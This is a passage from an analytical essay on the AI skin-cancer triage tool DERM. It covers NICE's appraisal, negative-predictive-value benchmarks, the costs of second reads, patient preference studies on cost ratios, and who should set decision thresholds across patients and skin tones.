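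NICE then received complaints that the committee had breached its published process. A resolution panel agreed that the committee had not followed the framework for early value assessments. The panel decided that if the committee had followed it, it would have recommended DERM for use while more evidence came in. NICE rewrote the recommendation and published it in May 2025 as *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*.

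The draft and the final guidance cite the same company figures from 27,747 lesions. The January 2024 papers already included an estimate that DERM could halve the number of urgent referrals reaching a dermatologist. DERM had gained a higher safety certification in the meantime, but the panel reversed its position mainly because it applied a more permissive test to the same evidence, and it did not put a new value on a missed melanoma.

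The final guidance omits the warning about 1 in 20 melanomas. The committee first finds "no evidence to suggest that DERM is less sensitive" than dermatologists, then later lists as a benefit that DERM "would not miss more cancers", which doesn't follow. In the Chelsea and Westminster trial, DERM missed four of 67 cancers and dermatologists working from pictures missed two. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial was too small to rule out that DERM misses twice as many. NICE notes that neither of the trials it relied on tested whether DERM and dermatologists were equally sensitive.

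### What the committee counted as benefit and harm

The committee hoped mainly to free up dermatologists' time. Urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer make up about 60% of dermatology referrals in the UK. Few turn out to be cancer, but they make people with painful conditions such as psoriasis wait longer.

It was unclear whether DERM would save time compared with teledermatology, in which dermatologists triage from photographs. The company's economic model gave DERM a specificity of 42%, while published estimates for teledermatology ranged from 35% to 84.3%. Among 10,000 referrals with 9,400 harmless lesions, DERM would clear about 3,950 of the harmless lesions and teledermatology between 3,290 and 7,920. Compared with teledermatology, DERM could therefore spare about 660 patients further assessment or send on nearly 4,000 more, depending on how good the existing service is. NICE concluded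 that DERM might be cost effective compared with seeing everyone in person, but was less certain about the comparison with good teledermatology.

The committee's list of outcomes included deaths, the spread of cancer, quality of life, anxiety and the cost of missed cancers. NICE's outside assessors also sketched an economic model. The committee approved of it because it captured the long-term consequences of misdiagnosing basal cell carcinomas, and asked the assessors to find a way to include staff capacity too. But the guidance doesn't give a figure for how many unneeded appointments are as bad as one missed melanoma. Such estimates are rare in this field. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, a 2026 review, found only three studies that addressed economic effects, only one of which had a formal cost-effectiveness model.

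The British Association of Dermatologists came closest to discussing the cost ratio. It told the committee that once hospitals dropped the second read, the key question would be "how the settings are dialed", because high sensitivity without high specificity would add to dermatologists' work. The committee made no recommendation about the settings.

Its lay members were more worried about missed cancers. In the NICE papers they quoted a patient who described life as "a countdown for the next one I may miss". They saw advantages, such as easier access and less embarrassment about undressing, but wanted safeguards to ensure an experienced dermatologist always reviewed the images. They also feared that patients whom a program had cleared wouldn't trust the result and would go back to their GP.

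Patients who have used the service seem more relaxed. NIHR ARC KSS's government-commissioned *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)* reports that 85% of those surveyed rated the service good or very good, and 13% were uncomfortable with AI helping to decide their diagnosis. But a dermatologist was checking DERM's discharges, and many of these patients found that reassuring.

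### The conditions

NICE's approval lasts three years. During this time the company must gather evidence and confirm every year that this work is on track, or NICE may withdraw the guidance. To reduce the risk of missed cancers, a health professional should review every case where the patient has black or brown skin, and someone must monitor DERM's performance regularly. NICE also suggests further protections "when necessary", including a national governance framework and professional review for other patients. NICE therefore allows a hospital to discharge most patients without a second read, which the lay members had opposed.

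The rule for darker skin reflects a lack of data. Among 976 lesions on the two darkest Fitzpatrick skin types, DERM missed no melanomas, giving a negative predictive value of 100%. But the committee noted that melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma are 20 to 30 times more common in white people. If melanoma were one-twentieth as common among these lesions as among all the lesions DERM assessed, the 976 would have included only one melanoma, and a program that cleared them all would have had a negative predictive value of 99.9%.

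NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025, revised March 2026) identifies two kinds of missing evidence as essential for a positive decision at the end of the three years: DERM's effect on workload, costs and waiting, and its accuracy on black and brown skin. A comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of teledermatology would strengthen the case but is not essential, although the 2025 guidance had listed that question first.

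The plan proposes two study designs. One compares hospitals that use DERM with similar hospitals that rely on teledermatology alone. The other compares a hospital before and after it adopts DERM, leaving out an initial period while staff learn the system. In both designs, researchers should collect results with and without a second read. They should also record each disagreement between DERM and current practice, which would help reveal automation bias.

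The list of data to collect has no separate entry for cancers that appear later in patients DERM discharged, but the plan mentions the national cancer registry as a possible source. Linking discharges to the registry would be the best way to find cancers that both DERM and a second reader had classified as harmless.

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends that hospitals obtain each patient's informed consent before DERM analyses a picture. It also says that new sites should consider starting with a second read, which they can drop "once there is local confidence in implementation practices", except for patients with black or brown skin. NHS England doesn't say how many cases this should take. If 300 second reads found no cancer, a hospital could be 95% confident only that a second reader would find cancer in fewer than one discharge in 100.

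Skin Analytics takes a narrow view of what NICE requires of hospitals. Its *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* states that only the company must gather evidence, and that hospitals can decide locally how to apply the risk-reduction measures. The company's platform can automatically send patients with darker skin to a clinician, which affects 2% to 4% of patients.

### The 99.8% benchmark

The case for dropping the second read often rests on one comparison, which the consultancy Edge Health made in NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024). When DERM ruled out melanoma, it was right 99.8% of the time, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. The paper proposes a negative predictive value of 99% as a safety target for such programs.

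DERM's figure comes from 33,693 lesions at ten NHS services, 835 of them melanomas. The figure for dermatologists comes from two studies with 47 melanomas between them, of which the dermatologists missed 13. Edge Health had found 19 studies of dermatologists working in person, but melanoma was much more common in most of them than in DERM's data. It kept the two in which melanoma was about equally common, because the negative predictive value depends heavily on prevalence:

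negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − prevalence) / [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence].

Matching prevalence was sensible but discarded most of the evidence. The formula can instead use the sensitivity and specificity that Edge Health pooled from all its studies. These were 86.8% and 82.4% for dermatologists in person, 92.2% and 87.9% for dermatologists working from pictures, and 92.9% and 81.8% for DERM.

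| Prevalence of melanoma | Clearing every lesion | Dermatologists in person | Dermatologists using pictures | DERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2.5% (DERM's data) | 97.5% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 8.1% | 91.9% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 96.1% | 97.8% | 97.9% |

At the prevalence in DERM's data, its lead over dermatologists who examine patients in person shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to 0.2, and its lead over those using pictures disappears. These estimates are rough, because many of the studies are decades old and included only lesions that someone had decided to remove. But they are a fairer guide than a sample of 47 melanomas, and they suggest that DERM is about as good as a dermatologist at ruling out melanoma from a picture.

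The 99% target is too easy to meet. With the same number of correct negatives, DERM could have missed 271 of the 835 melanomas, nearly a third, and still met it. A hospital where less than 1% of lesions were melanomas could meet it by discharging every patient.

The two sides of the comparison also used different standards to confirm diagnoses. Edge Health included only studies in which pathologists had confirmed the melanomas. DERM's data are open to verification bias, because a dermatologist's opinion often settled whether a lesion was benign.

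The 99.8% figure covers every lesion that DERM didn't label melanoma, including thousands that it labelled squamous cell carcinoma and sent to a dermatologist, so it doesn't describe the patients whom DERM would discharge. DERM gave 59 melanomas a different label. In 19 of those cases the label led to a review, but DERM would have discharged the other 40, or one in every 21 melanomas. This is very close to the committee's original warning. If DERM had labelled a third of all the lesions benign, those 40 would amount to one missed melanoma in every 280 discharges.

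At least 25 of the 40 had not grown beyond the top layer of the skin, so some might never have done harm. Birmingham supplied only a third of the lesions but accounted for 23 of the 40, and Edge Health couldn't find the reason, so a hospital can't assume that its own rate will match the national average. But by Edge Health's count, DERM also recognised 106 melanomas that hospital dermatologists had judged benign from pictures.

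### What a second read buys

NICE puts the price of a second read by the company's dermatologists at £17 a case. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, the 1,561 second reads of the early version's discharges would have cost about £26,500 and found 12 cancers, or about £2,200 per cancer. The 1,783 reads of the later version's discharges would have cost £30,300 and found none. Even if the discharges overturned in that many reads included about three cancers on average, they could include none by chance, so the true cost for the later version is probably at least £10,000 per cancer.

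The reading fee is the smaller part of the cost, because second readers also send on many patients who don't have cancer. The last column below adds the prices in Edge Health's paper, £13 for each remote review by a hospital dermatologist and £217 for each appointment, assuming one appointment for everyone the hospital didn't discharge remotely.

| Where | Second reads | Cancers found | Reading fee per cancer | With follow-up, per cancer |
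|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham and West Suffolk, early version | 1,561 | 12 | £2,200 | £9,700 |
| Government-commissioned evaluation | about 2,090 | 7 | £5,100 | £20,300 |
| Salford | 311 | 4 | £1,300 | £5,700 |

The second row comes from NIHR ARC KSS, whose second readers overturned 754 discharges, 36% of the total. Hospital dermatologists then discharged 307 of those patients. Most of the seven cancers were low-risk basal cell carcinomas.

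These totals leave out biopsies, which cost £554 each. But they count every appointment as a cost of the second read, even though some of the patients needed treatment for something other than cancer.

National estimates of the cost are higher. In the NHS England paper, Edge Health calculated that dropping the second read would save about £469,000 a year for a population of a million, mostly through fewer appointments and biopsies. NICE's assessors thought human review might raise sensitivity for cancer from 95% to 98%. If 6% of the roughly 10,000 referrals from such a population are cancers, the second read would find about 18 more of them, at £26,000 each. Skin Analytics estimates that second reads cost about £60,000 and add 900 appointments for every 10,000 referrals. If an appointment costs £217, that comes to £14,000 per extra cancer.

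Edge Health's budget calculation includes no cost for a missed cancer, whether from cancer progression, later treatment or the distress of a late diagnosis, as acknowledged in the paper. With those losses set at zero, the cheapest policy would be to discharge everybody. A hospital can use the calculation to estimate what it would save by dropping the second read, but it has to supply the value of the cancers it would miss. NIHR ARC KSS tried to include health effects but found little data on the harm from missed cancers.

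### When appointments run short

Many hospitals can't buy more appointments at £217, because there are too few dermatologists. NICE cites a national report that counted 159 full-time consultant vacancies in England. When a clinic is full, a needless referral also delays another patient, and the £217 price doesn't include that delay.

The loss matrix can include this as d, the harm that one extra appointment does to the other people waiting, measured in unneeded referrals. Patients with cancer take up appointments too, so d belongs in both boxes of the top row.

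| | Cancer | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Refer | d | 1 + d |
| Discharge | R | 0 |

The expected loss from referring a patient is now (1 − p) + d, and from discharging the patient it is still p × R. Referral is better when

p > (1 + d) / (1 + R).

With R = 49, the threshold is 2% if the clinic has spare capacity (d = 0), 3% if d is 0.5 and 4% if d is 1. A hospital with a long waiting list therefore has a reason to discharge more patients, even if it considers a missed cancer as bad as before.

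One extra appointment at a full clinic can cause a long total delay because it pushes back the patients after it. If a clinic sees 100 patients a week and stays full for a year, the extra appointment delays each of the next 5,200 patients by a hundredth of a week, which adds up to 52 weeks of waiting.

Some people in the queue have cancer. According to Marsden and colleagues, a quarter of melanomas are found among non-urgent referrals. If one waiting patient in 100 had a melanoma, and a year's delay were as bad as missing it altogether, those melanomas would add 0.01 × 49, or about 0.5, to d. If the same delay did the other 99 patients 0.3 units of harm each on average, they would add another 0.3. The threshold would then rise from 2% to about 3.6%. The figures in this example are invented, but they show that delays for people with eczema or psoriasis can account for a good part of the harm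 caused by a full clinic.

The argument works only if discharging a patient frees an appointment. The NICE committee doubted this, because DERM recognises few kinds of harmless lesion and gives no treatment. Someone with an inflamed patch of skin may leave the urgent pathway and join the routine queue. If half of the discharged patients joined that queue, each discharge would free only half an appointment on average, and the hospital should count only half of d.

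The evidence is mixed on whether reducing urgent appointments frees capacity. Edge Health reports that in Leicester, fewer urgent appointments led directly to more routine ones, while another hospital had noticed no extra capacity. In September 2026 Skin Analytics publicised a Chelsea and Westminster evaluation, claiming 62% more dermatologist capacity in the headline.

The shortage of dermatologists also makes a second read a bigger burden than its £17 fee suggests. The fee is 8% of the cost of an appointment, but hospital dermatologists take about seven minutes to review a lesion, nearly a quarter of a half-hour appointment. For the early version of DERM in Birmingham and West Suffolk, the second reads and the follow-up for patients without cancer were equivalent to about 44 appointments per cancer found when measured in money, and about 72 when measured in dermatologists' time. The company's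 contractors do many of these reads, but they come from the same small pool of specialists.

### The South East roll-out

In October 2026 NHS England's South East region began introducing DERM at all 18 of its trusts, which serve 9 million people. Stanciuc reported that the programme will run for three years. NICE's evidence period ends in May 2028, well before the programme does, and NICE had advised hospitals to consider that date when agreeing the length of contracts. National purchasing may also start before the evidence period ends. NHS England has consulted suppliers about AI triage for urgent skin referrals, with an estimated contract start of April 2027.

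Most of the figures in the announcement come from Skin Analytics. It says DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and is right 99.5% of the time when it rules one out. It expects the region to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first appointment, though the announcement also gives a figure of up to 40%. It estimates that these discharges would free 13,500 consultant hours a year, or about 27,000 appointments.

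Independent figures are less consistent. NIHR ARC KSS estimated that DERM saves an average trust 2,600 appointments a year, which would be about 47,000 across 18 trusts. But that estimate compares DERM with seeing every patient in person, so much of the saving comes from using photographs, with or without DERM. In the same evaluation, teledermatology without DERM returned £2.50 for every £1 spent, and DERM in hospitals returned £1.70, or £2.00 without the second read. The data were biased towards teledermatology because they came largely from the best services.

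At the referral rate in Edge Health's paper, 9 million people would generate about 90,000 urgent referrals a year. If DERM discharged a third of these patients with no second read, that would be about 30,000 people a year. By the company's own figure of 99.5%, roughly 150 of them would have skin cancer, and at the rate that Earnshaw and colleagues found in Salford, nearly 400 would. Dermatologists would have missed some of these cancers too.

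Based on the company's estimate of 27,000 appointments, the region would free about 180 appointments for each missed cancer if the company's accuracy figure holds, but only about 70 if Salford's does. A hospital that considers a missed cancer as bad as 100 unneeded appointments should therefore drop the second read if the company's figure is right, but keep it if Salford's is.

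## Who should choose the costs

Patients didn't choose the cost ratio in any of these cases. Companies set it for MelaFind, DermaSensor and DERM, and dermatologists wrote the reward tables for Barata and colleagues. Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel, Abhinav Jha and Anya Plutynski think patients should have a say. In their 2022 *Nature Medicine* commentary, *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, they argue that developers shouldn't build one threshold into a diagnostic program and apply it to everybody.

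### The argument against a built-in threshold

In breast screening, for example, a program estimates the probability of cancer from a mammogram, and someone has to use that probability to decide whether to call the woman back. The developer can fix a threshold, so that the doctor sees only "recall recommended". The program can instead show the doctor the probability. Or it can use a questionnaire, completed before the scan, about how the woman weighs a false alarm against a missed cancer.

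Birch and colleagues reject the fixed threshold because two women with identical scans can reasonably disagree about which mistake is worse, and a fixed threshold gives neither of them a say. Stanford HAI explains that deciding whether to investigate a scan means choosing between two risks, which patients weigh differently.

Autonomous discharge with DERM has the two features that Birch and colleagues dislike most, a fixed threshold and no clinician. A second read adds a clinician, but that clinician has only the pictures and doesn't know what the patient would prefer.

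This argument builds on an older one, which philosophers call the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In the classic version, published in 1953, Richard Rudner noted that we would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

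"This lesion is benign" is closer to the claim about the drug. A rule with cost ratio R calls a lesion benign only if the probability that it is harmless is at least R / (1 + R), which is 95% for a ratio of 19 and 98% for a ratio of 49. A company whose program prints "benign" has therefore also judged how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. This is the case for showing doctors the classifier's score. Doing so removes most of the maker's influence over the costs, but the maker still decides what counts as cancer in the training data. If it counts severely atypical moles, as DermaSensor's pivotal study did, the probabilities rise. The maker also decides when a probability is reliable enough to show. Birch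 and colleagues suggest giving a range of probabilities where the training images were few or unrepresentative.

The bioethicist McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, raised a similar worry about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. She argued that if the value judgements in such a system are fixed and hidden, medicine risks returning to the days when doctors decided what was good for patients. She wanted "value-flexible" systems that respond to each patient's goals and help doctors discuss them.

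Ezio Di Nucci objected that McDougall confused AI with machine learning, overlooked how large datasets could help to personalise medicine, and blurred the difference between giving advice and making a decision. Debrabander and Mertes later revisited the dispute in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (2021). Di Nucci's point about advice is a fair defence of DermaSensor, since a doctor can ignore the device's advice, but it doesn't apply to autonomous discharge, where the program's label is the decision. Personalisation through data also doesn't answer McDougall's main concern, because a large dataset may improve the estimate of a patient's risk but can't show how much she would mind a scar.

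Birch and colleagues concede that some patients will have no preference or won't want to give one, so every program needs a sensible default. In a service with tens of thousands of urgent referrals a year, most patients would probably get that default, which someone other than the patient has to choose.

### Makers, regulators, hospitals and doctors

The maker knows the program best because it has seen how the scores behave on many thousands of lesions. A study of the product's safety also means little if someone changes the settings afterwards. But the maker sells the product, and its commercial motives have little to do with what patients want. A missed melanoma can bring a lawsuit and bad publicity, while other people pay for needless biopsies, so a company may prefer a very cautious setting. A company that advertises how many appointments its program saves has a reason to prefer a less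 cautious one.

The same suspicion applies to anyone who shapes a program. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* reports Isaac Kohane's view that human feedback during training teaches a system whose perspective to put first. Kohane, who studies medical computing, says this could be the doctor's, the administrator's or the insurer's.

A regulator doesn't profit from sales, has to explain its decisions in public and can hold every company to the same standard. But regulators and professional bodies have been reluctant to set such a standard. The FDA's advisers declined to endorse accuracy targets in 2022. According to the review *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence*, the European dermatology academy also avoided naming a minimum accuracy for skin apps, and the reviewers agree that a fixed minimum might do more harm than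 good.

This reluctance is reasonable, because a regulator knows too little about each clinic to choose the right cut-off for it. DermaSensor's one national cut-off implied a cost ratio of between 15 and 28 in its trial, but would imply a ratio of more than 100 in a practice where 2% of lesions are cancer. A regulator could, however, require makers to publish the ratio that each setting implies at several prevalences, so that others could at least make an informed choice.

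Hospitals know their own prevalence and the length of their waiting lists, and both belong in the calculation. They can also find out what happened to the patients they discharged. But they have a financial conflict of interest. The hospital saves an appointment each time the program discharges someone, while the patient bears most of the harm of a missed cancer, and the cost of treating it may fall in another year's budget. A hospital under pressure might persuade itself that the ratio that clears its waiting list is the right one. Legal responsibility only partly checks this, because a hospital can be responsible for discharges under a threshold it didn't choose.

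The doctor and the patient should choose the threshold for a biopsy together. The doctor can talk to the patient, and may know that she takes blood thinners or that her brother died of melanoma. Vickers and colleagues suggest that the doctor ask how many biopsies would be worth doing to find one cancer, among patients with similar health and similar views of the risks. A doctor who would do at most ten has a threshold of 10%, and would do a biopsy if the chance of cancer were at least that high.

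In the prospective studies that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues pooled, dermatologists' sensitivity for melanoma ranged from 41.8% to 96.6%, and their specificity from 29.3% to 97.0%. Differences in skill and in the patients explain part of this variation. In *Choosing to biopsy or refer suspicious melanocytic lesions in general practice*, 285 GPs considered the same three imaginary cases, which removes the differences between patients.

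| Cases in which the GP would do a biopsy | GPs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 29 | 10% |
| Two | 111 | 39% |
| One | 61 | 21% |
| None | 84 | 30% |

Even this doesn't measure only how GPs weigh the two errors. The most common reason for not doing a biopsy was discomfort with the procedure, and a GP who avoids doing one can refer the patient to someone else. GPs trained in biopsy were more likely to choose it. *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* notes that training and experience substantially change how many lesions doctors biopsy for each melanoma they find. A patient would struggle to tell whether her doctor's caution reflects her own wishes or the doctor's training.

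Patients will have the scar or the untreated cancer, so they have the best claim to choose which to risk. But it is hard to find out what they want, because their answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

### Preferences that give a cost ratio

The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes the largest study of skin-cancer AI, a choice experiment with more than 2,300 patients, members of the public and GPs. Participants chose repeatedly between imaginary options that differed in features including accuracy, cost, place of use, backing from clinical guidelines and the range of skin tones in the program's development and testing. Researchers inferred from these choices how much each feature mattered to people.

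All three groups cared most about avoiding missed cancers, and GPs cared about this even more than the others. People also preferred a tool used by a clinician at a GP surgery to one they would use alone at home. The priority given to missed cancers is strong evidence that R should be well above 1, but a hospital can't derive a threshold from a ranking. It needs to know how many false alarms people would accept to avoid one missed cancer.

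In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (2013), Boone, Mallett and colleagues asked that question about bowel cancer screening. They analysed the answers of 72 patients and 50 professionals, who compared a standard scan with an imaginary one that found 95% of cancers instead of 85%. The imaginary scan would find one more cancer among 5,000 people screened. The researchers then lowered its specificity in steps from 95% to 10% to see when people would go back to the standard scan.

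The median patient accepted 4,250 extra false alarms, the largest number offered, to find one extra cancer, while the median professional accepted 1,250. These figures would rule out autonomous discharge if they were used as cost ratios for skin cancer. The maker estimates that one in 200 lesions DERM labels benign is a skin cancer, so discharging that group makes sense only if the cost ratio R is below 199.

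But the experiment also gives reasons to doubt the figure of 4,250. When the scan was looking for polyps, growths that may turn into cancer, patients accepted only 22 false alarms for each extra polyp found. Part of this gap must be due to polyps being less dangerous. Yet the largest fall in specificity that the median patient accepted was fairly similar in the two cases, at 85 percentage points for cancer and 55 for polyps. The cost ratios differ by a factor of nearly 200 mainly because polyps were 125 times as common as cancers in the example. If people were reacting to the percentages, the high ratio for cancer reflects the rarity of bowel cancer more than their fear of it. Boone and colleagues did try to prevent this by also showing the numbers of people, in words and pictures.

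Emphasis also affected people's answers. Of the 47 people who at first preferred the better scan no matter how many false alarms it gave, 16 changed their minds after seeing extra screens about the harms. It is hard to say which answer was their real preference.

A newer experiment gives a far lower ratio. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) asked 1,018 people in the UK to choose between screening programmes for an unnamed cancer. Each option showed the outcomes for 1,000 people over a lifetime of screening, including deaths, false positives and false negatives.

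The published coefficients measure how much each extra event puts people off a programme. They are about 0.022 for a false negative and 0.002 for a false positive, so one missed cancer weighed about as much as ten false alarms. The participants saw deaths separately, however, and one death weighed about as much as 140 false alarms. To get a ratio for melanoma, the two have to be combined:

R ≈ 10 + 140 × q,

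where q is the chance that missing the cancer leads to a death. If q is one in ten, R is about 24 and the threshold is 4%. (The false-positive coefficient is rounded to a single digit, so the true ratio could be about a fifth lower or a third higher.)

The participants differed sharply, which these averages don't show. About two-thirds wanted screening almost regardless of its harms, and would probably have chosen it even if it prevented no deaths. Only about a quarter traded benefits against harms in the way that a cost ratio assumes. Most participants found the task difficult. The patient and public representatives who helped to design the survey had recommended leaving the harms out, but Dennison and colleagues included them.

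Research on breast screening has found a similar spread. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes a European survey in which over 60% of women would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer, or about seven false alarms per cancer. Many of them might have accepted more, so seven is a minimum. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* (2024) includes a survey of 479 Americans, of whom 80% would accept 100 false positives for each life saved, 63% would accept 500 and 37% would accept 10,000. A life saved is worth more than a cancer found, so the equivalent number per cancer is lower. If one missed melanoma in ten led to a death, accepting 500 false alarms per life saved would mean accepting 50 per melanoma found, which corresponds to a threshold of about 2%.

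| Who answered | False alarms accepted | Threshold if used as a cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, bowel cancer (Boone and colleagues) | 4,250 per cancer | 0.02% |
| Professionals, bowel cancer (same study) | 1,250 per cancer | 0.08% |
| Patients, bowel polyps (same study) | 22 per polyp | 4.3% |
| UK public, unnamed cancer (Dennison and colleagues) | about 24 per cancer, if one missed cancer in ten is fatal | 4% |

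A hospital can't take a threshold for melanoma straight from this table, because none of the studies behind it concerned skin. A false alarm in bowel screening usually means a colonoscopy, which is much more unpleasant than a skin biopsy. That difference should raise the ratio for skin, while the less deadly carcinomas should lower it.

The studies also differ on who worries more about missed cancers. In the Bristol study GPs worried more than patients, but in the bowel study patients worried more than professionals. One explanation is that patients blame GPs for missed cancers, while the professionals in the bowel study included the specialists, nurses and radiographers who deal with false alarms. If so, each profession's preferences partly reflect the problems it deals with, which is an argument against letting any one profession choose the costs alone.

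### Preferences that measure trust

Most surveys about skin-cancer AI ask whether people would trust it or feel comfortable with it. *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Telemedicine in Dermatology* (McRae, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews many of them. In a survey of 603 patients at two British hospitals, 12.1% said they would accept a diagnosis from AI alone. HealthExec's *Patients with possible skin cancer trust AI to help* reports that in a German survey of about 300 people, more than 40% would trust a standalone system and 94% would welcome AI as an aid to their doctor. The German researchers recruited online, partly through melanoma support groups, so the two samples are hardly comparable.

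*Patient perspectives of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Kawsar, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) is more directly relevant to autonomous discharge. It reports a survey, funded by Skin Analytics, of 268 patients in the Chelsea and Westminster trial of DERM. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median score was 70 for confidence in computers helping doctors with diagnosis and treatment plans. It was also 70 for preferring a computer's assessment to waiting weeks for a dermatologist. Patients whom the hospital discharged or gave a routine appointment, the group affected by autonomous discharge, were less favourable than those it sent for a biopsy or urgent appointment.

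In the experiment reported in *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026) showed 879 Dutch adults imaginary results from an app and varied whether a dermatologist had supervised the advice. Average trust was 77 out of 100 with supervision and 66 without, and supervision also made people more likely to say they would follow the advice. Patients who don't believe a reassuring result may come back, taking up appointments that a hospital hopes to free.

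None of these scores can be used to set a threshold, because people can trust a program that misses too many cancers or distrust one whose settings match their own values. Two studies that looked at money can't be used to set one either. In *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Screening*, Jagemann, Wensing and colleagues (2024) varied who provided the screening, its price and the waiting time, but not the number of errors. European Medical Journal's *AI Skin Cancer Detection Apps Gain Value with Dermatologist Input* reports a warning from Dutch researchers that what people would pay for a skin app doesn't necessarily show how important they think it is.

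The trust surveys are relevant to who should take part in the decision. People consistently want a clinician involved, as NICE's lay members did. So did the American patient groups that Birch and colleagues surveyed, and most respondents also disliked the idea that a doctor or program might hide uncertainty about their scan from them.

### One lesion, two patients

Suppose two patients have the same kind of lesion, each with a 3% chance of being cancer. One considers a missed cancer as bad as 20 unneeded referrals, and the other considers it as bad as 99.

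| | Patient with a ratio of 20 | Patient with a ratio of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 4.8% | 1% |
| Expected loss if discharged | 0.60 | 2.97 |
| Expected loss if referred | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Better decision | Discharge | Refer |

Among 1,000 patients of the first kind, 30 would go home with a cancer, and among 1,000 of the second kind, 970 would have an appointment they didn't need. Both results look bad afterwards, but each follows from what the patients said they wanted.

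A single threshold of 2% would refer everyone, and each patient with the lower ratio would lose 0.37 units by their own reckoning. A single threshold of 4% would discharge everyone, and each patient with the higher ratio would lose 2 units. If a hospital doesn't know which kind of patient it has, and the two kinds are equally common, the cautious default does less harm. (This assumes that an unneeded referral is equally unpleasant for both. Someone might have a ratio of 20 because they dread surgery, not because they worry less about cancer.)

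Other specialties already allow for such differences. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, a 2026 study of prostate cancer, compares biopsy thresholds of 20%, 25% and 30% without treating any as right for everybody. Raising the threshold from 25% to 30% avoided 21 more biopsies but missed six more cancers. The study suggests that a higher threshold may suit patients who particularly want to avoid a biopsy or have a limited life expectancy.

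Two people with the same lesion can get different care and still be treated equally, if equality means giving the same weight to each person's values. Doctors accept this whenever a patient refuses an operation that another patient would choose. But refusing an operation frees a place, whereas the patient with the ratio of 99 is asking for an appointment at a clinic that other people are waiting for.

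The quantity d from the previous section, the harm that an extra appointment does to others in the queue, helps to separate these questions. The threshold is (1 + d) / (1 + R). A patient can reasonably choose R, which concerns harm to herself, but she has no special authority over d. With d at 0.8, the two thresholds become 8.6% and 1.8%, so the decisions for a lesion with a 3% chance of being cancer stay the same. The cautious patient would lose her appointment only if d were above 2.

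A hospital would also need an upper limit on R. A patient with the bowel study's ratio of 4,250 would want a referral for almost any mark on the skin, and if many patients asked for this, the hospital could discharge almost nobody. Marchetti and colleagues used ratios up to 49 for melanoma biopsies. With 49 as the limit, the patient with a ratio of 99 would still get her appointment in an uncrowded clinic, because her lesion's 3% risk is above the 2% referral threshold at that limit.

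A subtler objection to tailored thresholds is that they could harm patients with less education. In the bowel study, patients who refused every trade they were offered were older, poorer and had left school earlier than those who traded. If their answers expressed real values, tailored thresholds would give these patients more of the appointments they want, which seems fair. But if some of them hadn't understood the question, they would have more unnecessary surgery because of that misunderstanding.

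The wording of the question could also change the decision. If the cautious patient gave a ratio of 99 when asked about "missing a cancer", but 30 when a nurse asked how many biopsies she would put up with, her threshold would rise from 1% to 3.2% and she would go home. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2025) notes that people's attitudes can change after information or discussion, and their stated preferences may not match what they would choose. A conversation with a doctor who can ask the question in more than one way is probably safer than a form.

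For these reasons, the patient should set R when there is time to discuss it, within limits that apply to everyone. When there isn't time, as in remote triage, the hospital should set and publish a default that patients help choose. The classifier's maker should supply trustworthy probabilities and settings for applying the chosen R.

### One threshold for every skin tone

Skin tone raises a different problem because the differences come from the program, not from what patients want. Suppose that a score of 2% means a 2% risk on light skin but a 6% risk on dark skin. A hospital that refers everyone who scores at least 2% then requires three times the risk before it refers a patient with dark skin. The implied cost ratio is 49 for patients with light skin and about 16 for patients with dark skin. The hospital is therefore treating a missed cancer as about a third as serious in patients with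 dark skin, though nobody there may have intended it.

The hospital would need a lower cut-off for dark skin to apply the same cost ratio to both groups. If the program understates the odds by the same factor at every score, the right cut-off is a score of about 0.65%. Using a separate cut-off for each group would then apply the same risk threshold to both, as would recalibrating the program for each group.

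Melanoma is much rarer on dark skin, so a program trained mostly on images of light skin might instead overstate the risk and lead to needless biopsies. No study described so far has measured which error occurs at the low scores where hospitals make decisions.

Some people would prefer to equalise sensitivity, so that the program catches the same share of cancers in every group. This conflicts with using the same cost ratio when prevalence differs, although it sounds fairer. Suppose 4% of lesions on light skin and 0.2% of those on dark skin are cancerous, and the program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 75% for both.

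| Per 1,000 lesions | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 36 | 1.8 |
| Cancers missed | 4 | 0.2 |
| False alarms | 240 | 250 |
| False alarms per cancer found | 7 | 139 |

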